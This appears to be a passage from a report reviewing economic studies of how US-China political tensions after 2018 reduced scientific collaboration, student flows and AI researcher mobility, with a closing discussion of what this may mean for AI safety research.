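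The Chinese text of Framework 3.0 ends with a page of acknowledgements. Comparing the people or institutions thanked there with the participants in IDAIS, the Singapore meetings and the International AI Safety Report would show how many links the drafting process had to those discussions. Interviews with the drafters could then establish which sources they used.

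## Studies of political restrictions and migration

Growth in joint work between American and Chinese researchers slowed around 2019 to 2021. The China Initiative, the pandemic and the rapid growth of Chinese science overlapped in those years, so the trend alone can't show which of them mattered. Economists have tried to separate their effects by comparing researchers exposed to the political pressure with similar researchers who were not. Most of their studies cover the life sciences or science as a whole, and their data end between 2019 and 2023.

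### Comparing researchers with and without Chinese ties

The usual design is difference-in-differences. In this invented example, two groups of American scientists had foreign co-authors before 2018, but only one had co-authors in China.

| Average papers per year | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with co-authors in China | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Scientists with co-authors elsewhere | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
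| Difference between the changes | | | −0.5 |

The first group's output fell from 5.0 to 4.8 papers a year, while the second group's rose by 0.3 over the same period. If the first group's output would have risen as much without the political pressure, it would have reached 5.3, so the pressure reduced it by 0.5 papers a year, or about 9%.

The result depends on that assumption. The first group might instead have grown by the same percentage as the second, reaching 5.5 papers, and the loss would be 0.7 papers, or 13%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so economists check whether the two groups followed similar paths before it. They may also rerun the analysis with a false date, such as 2010, when nothing happened. If an effect still appears, the method is picking up something other than the event.

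The design also fails if the event affects the comparison group. Geng, Wu and Chen compared 29 innovative countries between 2016 and 2022. They found that the China Initiative significantly reduced collaboration between the United States and China and also affected China's collaboration with some other advanced economies. A study that uses one of those economies for comparison could therefore give a wrong estimate of the damage.

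### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of them concerned China.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had written with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared them with 78,086 who had written only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Their equation, in words, is:

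outcome = β × (ties to China × after 2018) + the scientist's usual level + the year's usual level + (the scientist's traits × year) + chance

The outcome is the logarithm of a scientist's papers or citations in a year, and β is the estimated effect. The scientist's usual level accounts for permanent differences between scientists, such as training, and the year's level accounts for anything that affects everyone equally. The last adjustment allows trends to differ by scientists' earlier output and by whether they are of Asian heritage.

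Scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer papers than expected, or one fewer every eight years for someone who writes six a year. Citations to their papers fell by about 10%, which could mean that their work got weaker or others became less willing to cite it.

The two groups followed similar paths until 2018 and diverged in 2019, before the pandemic. Excluding papers about COVID-19 did not change the result. The loss was larger in fields with more American-Chinese collaboration, as one would expect if the cause were political.

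The investigated scientists were too few to account for most of the loss. Universities with publicly reported investigations also fared no worse than others, so the pressure seems to have affected many scientists who were never investigated. Most of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and several had changed their research direction.

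*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in research direction across science and engineering. It matched two groups of scientists in the United States. The 6,926 in the first group had each written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013, while the 13,685 in the second had foreign co-authors only in other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. Its total funding was 10.8% lower, though that estimate is less certain.

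Li and colleagues measured changes of topic by comparing the journals cited in scientists' new papers with those cited in their older ones. From 2019 on, scientists with Chinese ties moved further from their old topics. Many moved before they won any new grant, so new funding was not the only reason.

Scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average. Switching didn't help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology it was associated with larger losses. The average benefit is uncertain because scientists chose whether to switch. Those with a promising second topic may have been the most likely to do so, and they might have won grants anyway.

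By the end of 2021, 8% of the group with Chinese ties had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The losses were concentrated in engineering and computing, and in mathematics and the physical sciences, so this result is more relevant to AI than the one for medicine. But Li and colleagues defined stopping as three years without a paper, so a computer scientist who joined a company that keeps its research secret would count as having stopped.

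Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of finding comparable groups by running an experiment. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, they asked American policymakers and scientists in the United States to judge research proposals that were identical except for whether a key partner worked in China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the proposal outright when the partner was in China, and more likely to attach conditions. The penalty was similar across scientific fields, and Asian scientists applied it too. Opinions given in an experiment aren't funding decisions, but the result makes it more plausible that having a partner in China became a handicap.

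### Researchers in China

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of researchers in China. The first is 23,662 researchers who relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had no European ones. The second is 17,858 researchers who relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. China's growth and the pandemic should have affected both groups, while the American restrictions applied directly only to the first.

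After 2018, the first group's joint papers with Americans fell by about 7% compared with the second group's papers with Europeans, and by about 14% in leading journals. The first group's total output fell by only about 1%, because its members found other partners. But those partners had weaker publication records, and citations to the group's papers fell by 6%.

Researchers became less likely to publish with a new or recent American partner, but slightly more likely to publish with one they had known for over five years. Citations fell most for the most cited third of researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominate.

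When Aghion and colleagues tested a false start date of 2010, they found no break in the trend. But without adjustments for differences such as field and seniority, the two groups often didn't follow parallel paths even before 2018, so the result depends on those adjustments being right. Aghion and colleagues also note that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect. They use "China Initiative" to mean all the American restrictions of 2018, including the NIH investigations, so they can't say which policy caused the harm.

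Their figures for Chinese research as a whole are easier to interpret. A paper counts towards each region in proportion to its authors there.

| Share of Chinese researchers' work | American co-authors, 2017 | American co-authors, 2021 | European co-authors, 2017 | European co-authors, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Citations | 7% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Papers in leading journals | 12% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

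The European share did not fall along with the American share, as it should have if Chinese researchers had simply needed foreigners less. This is good evidence that something specific to the United States contributed to the decline before 2022.

Aghion and colleagues then estimated the loss for China as a whole. The most exposed researchers in their study had lost about four times as many leading-journal papers as expected from the Americans' share of authorship. Applying that ratio to the five-point fall in the table gives a loss of about 20%. On this estimate, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all Chinese researchers depended on their American partners as much as the most dependent ones did.

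Political tension also seems to affect what scientists cite. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used Britain for comparison and found that the share of references to American papers in Chinese papers fell by 4–7% after 2016. For references to recent papers, the share fell by 10–12%. American scientists' citations of Chinese work showed no such decline. Chinese scientists could still read most American papers, but they may have had fewer colleagues and visitors to tell them about new work, which could explain the drop.

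Flynn and colleagues found no fall in the number of papers by Chinese scientists who had relied on American research. That is compatible with the other Chinese study, in which output also barely changed but the quality of partners and the number of citations fell.

### Students and career moves

Joint work probably depends heavily on researchers who have moved between the two countries, and nearly all of them have Asian ancestry, as does the group that felt most under suspicion. AlShebli and colleagues estimated the share from names at 98.8% for AI scientists who moved from China to the United States and 96.0% for those who moved the other way.

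In one study, moves between the United States and China rose in both directions until 2021, when the data end. But the study counted only people who had already published in the country they left, which excludes most students who went abroad for a doctorate. Flynn and colleagues used online CVs to follow students in science and engineering. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. Together, these figures imply that about 18% fewer Chinese graduates remained there. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

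The effect extended to ethnically Chinese students from outside China, which suggests that hostility mattered as well as visa rules. It could take years to show up in joint papers, because a student who would have started in 2019 might have finished around 2024 and only then begun to lead projects with former classmates in Beijing.

There is also anecdotal evidence from computer science. In April 2026 a professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

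Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities. Nearly half had taken up their posts in the previous seven years. Wang took this as a sign that political tension had driven out older professors, but it is weak evidence of that because rapid hiring alone could produce the same result. If the number of professors had grown by 10% a year and nobody had left, 49% would have arrived within seven years. Nearly half of the 2024 appointments were in AI.

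Three studies of leading AI researchers suggest that Chinese researchers increasingly stay in China, though established researchers in the United States have mostly remained there.

MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, tracked where researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS had earned their first degrees and where they worked. The share with first degrees from China rose from about 29% in its 2019 sample to 47% in its 2022 sample. The share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Researchers submitted the 2022 papers that May, before the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT, so neither can explain the change.

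Sheehan and Zhuang, at the Carnegie Endowment, later tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Without a matching group from a country such as India or Germany, it is hard to tell whether losing 13 in six years is a lot.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had only ever studied or worked in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek is only one company and is known for hiring recent graduates of Chinese universities, so its staff may be unusual. Still, its papers show that a Chinese team can reach the frontier of AI with few members trained abroad.

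### Other explanations for the change after 2022

Zhang and colleagues date the split in worldwide AI collaboration to 2022–2025, after the period covered by most of the data in the causal studies. Several causes could have produced the split.

The growth of China's own research community is the strongest alternative to politics as an explanation for the decline in collaboration between the two countries. A language-model researcher in Shanghai who needed a partner in California in 2012 may now have a dozen suitable colleagues in the same city. The Wire China reports that authors based in China led 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice the share in 2020. Gallo and colleagues found that the two countries began drifting apart in AI in the early 2000s, long before the restrictions. Europe's share in Chinese research held steady,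 which counts against this explanation because domestic growth should have reduced that share too, but this evidence covers only science as a whole and only the years up to 2021. Repeating the comparison for AI papers from 2022 to 2026 would be one of the most useful tests available.

The pandemic may also have reduced joint work after a delay. China's borders stayed largely closed until January 2023, so visits that would have led to joint papers in 2023 or 2024 didn't take place. The pandemic can't explain the losses American life scientists suffered in 2019. If it caused the later fall in joint AI papers between the United States and China, China's joint papers with Europe should have dipped too, and both should have begun to recover by now.

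International collaboration may have weakened more generally. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* finds that the share of NIH-funded papers with a co-author abroad fell from a peak of 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023. Some of that fall may come from the loss of Chinese partners, since China was the largest foreign partner in the life sciences.

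If companies published less, the number of joint papers would also fall, even if their researchers talked to each other as much as before. This matters more in AI than in chemistry or medicine, because companies do so much of the leading work. An analyst could remove every paper with a company author and check whether the trend in joint university papers matches the overall trend. If it does, reduced publishing by companies isn't the main cause.

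Changes in the databases are harder to rule out. At the end of 2021, Microsoft closed the database that AlShebli and colleagues used, so anyone extending their series has to switch sources just as the period of interest begins. Comparing two groups within one database helps if the database misses the same proportion of papers from each.

The effect of the chip controls would be especially hard to isolate. An economist might compare Chinese researchers who train large models, and so need the restricted chips, with those whose work requires little computing power. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began, and it transformed research on large models while barely affecting some other topics. The two groups would therefore have diverged after 2022 even without the controls.

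### How much applies to safety research

The causal studies are too broad to give an estimate for AI safety, and the field may be too small for anyone to produce a precise one. Using very large samples, Jia and colleagues estimated a 10% fall in citations, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.8 points. With 1% of those samples, about 350 exposed scientists and 780 others, the standard error would be ten times larger, and the same estimate would be compatible with anything from a 23% loss to a 6% gain. Few fields as small as AI safety have even 350 American researchers with Chinese co-authors.

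The findings on students probably apply best to AI safety. Safety groups recruit from the same doctoral programmes as the rest of machine learning, so if fewer graduates of Tsinghua and Peking University come to the United States, fewer will join American safety groups. The size of the drop is unknown, because students who are especially keen on safety might come anyway, since American non-profits offer safety jobs that barely exist in China.

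The funding results probably apply less well to AI safety. American scientists lost mainly federal funding, while philanthropists and companies pay for much of the American work on AI safety. A researcher with a private grant has less to fear from a federal investigation. But the wish to avoid scrutiny also affected many scientists who were never investigated, and private funders worry about their reputations too.

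Government attention could encourage or discourage collaboration on AI safety. Officials in both countries now describe safety as a subject for cooperation, which might make a joint paper on detecting deception in models easier to defend than one on chip design. Some scientists with Chinese ties could even move into safety because it is a less sensitive topic. But other parts of the field bear directly on national security. A researcher in either country who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a power grid has good reason to avoid a foreign co-author.

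If that is right, joint work should have declined less on interpretability and alignment than on cyberattacks and biological risk. This is conjecture, but anyone with several years of safety papers sorted by topic and affiliation could test it.
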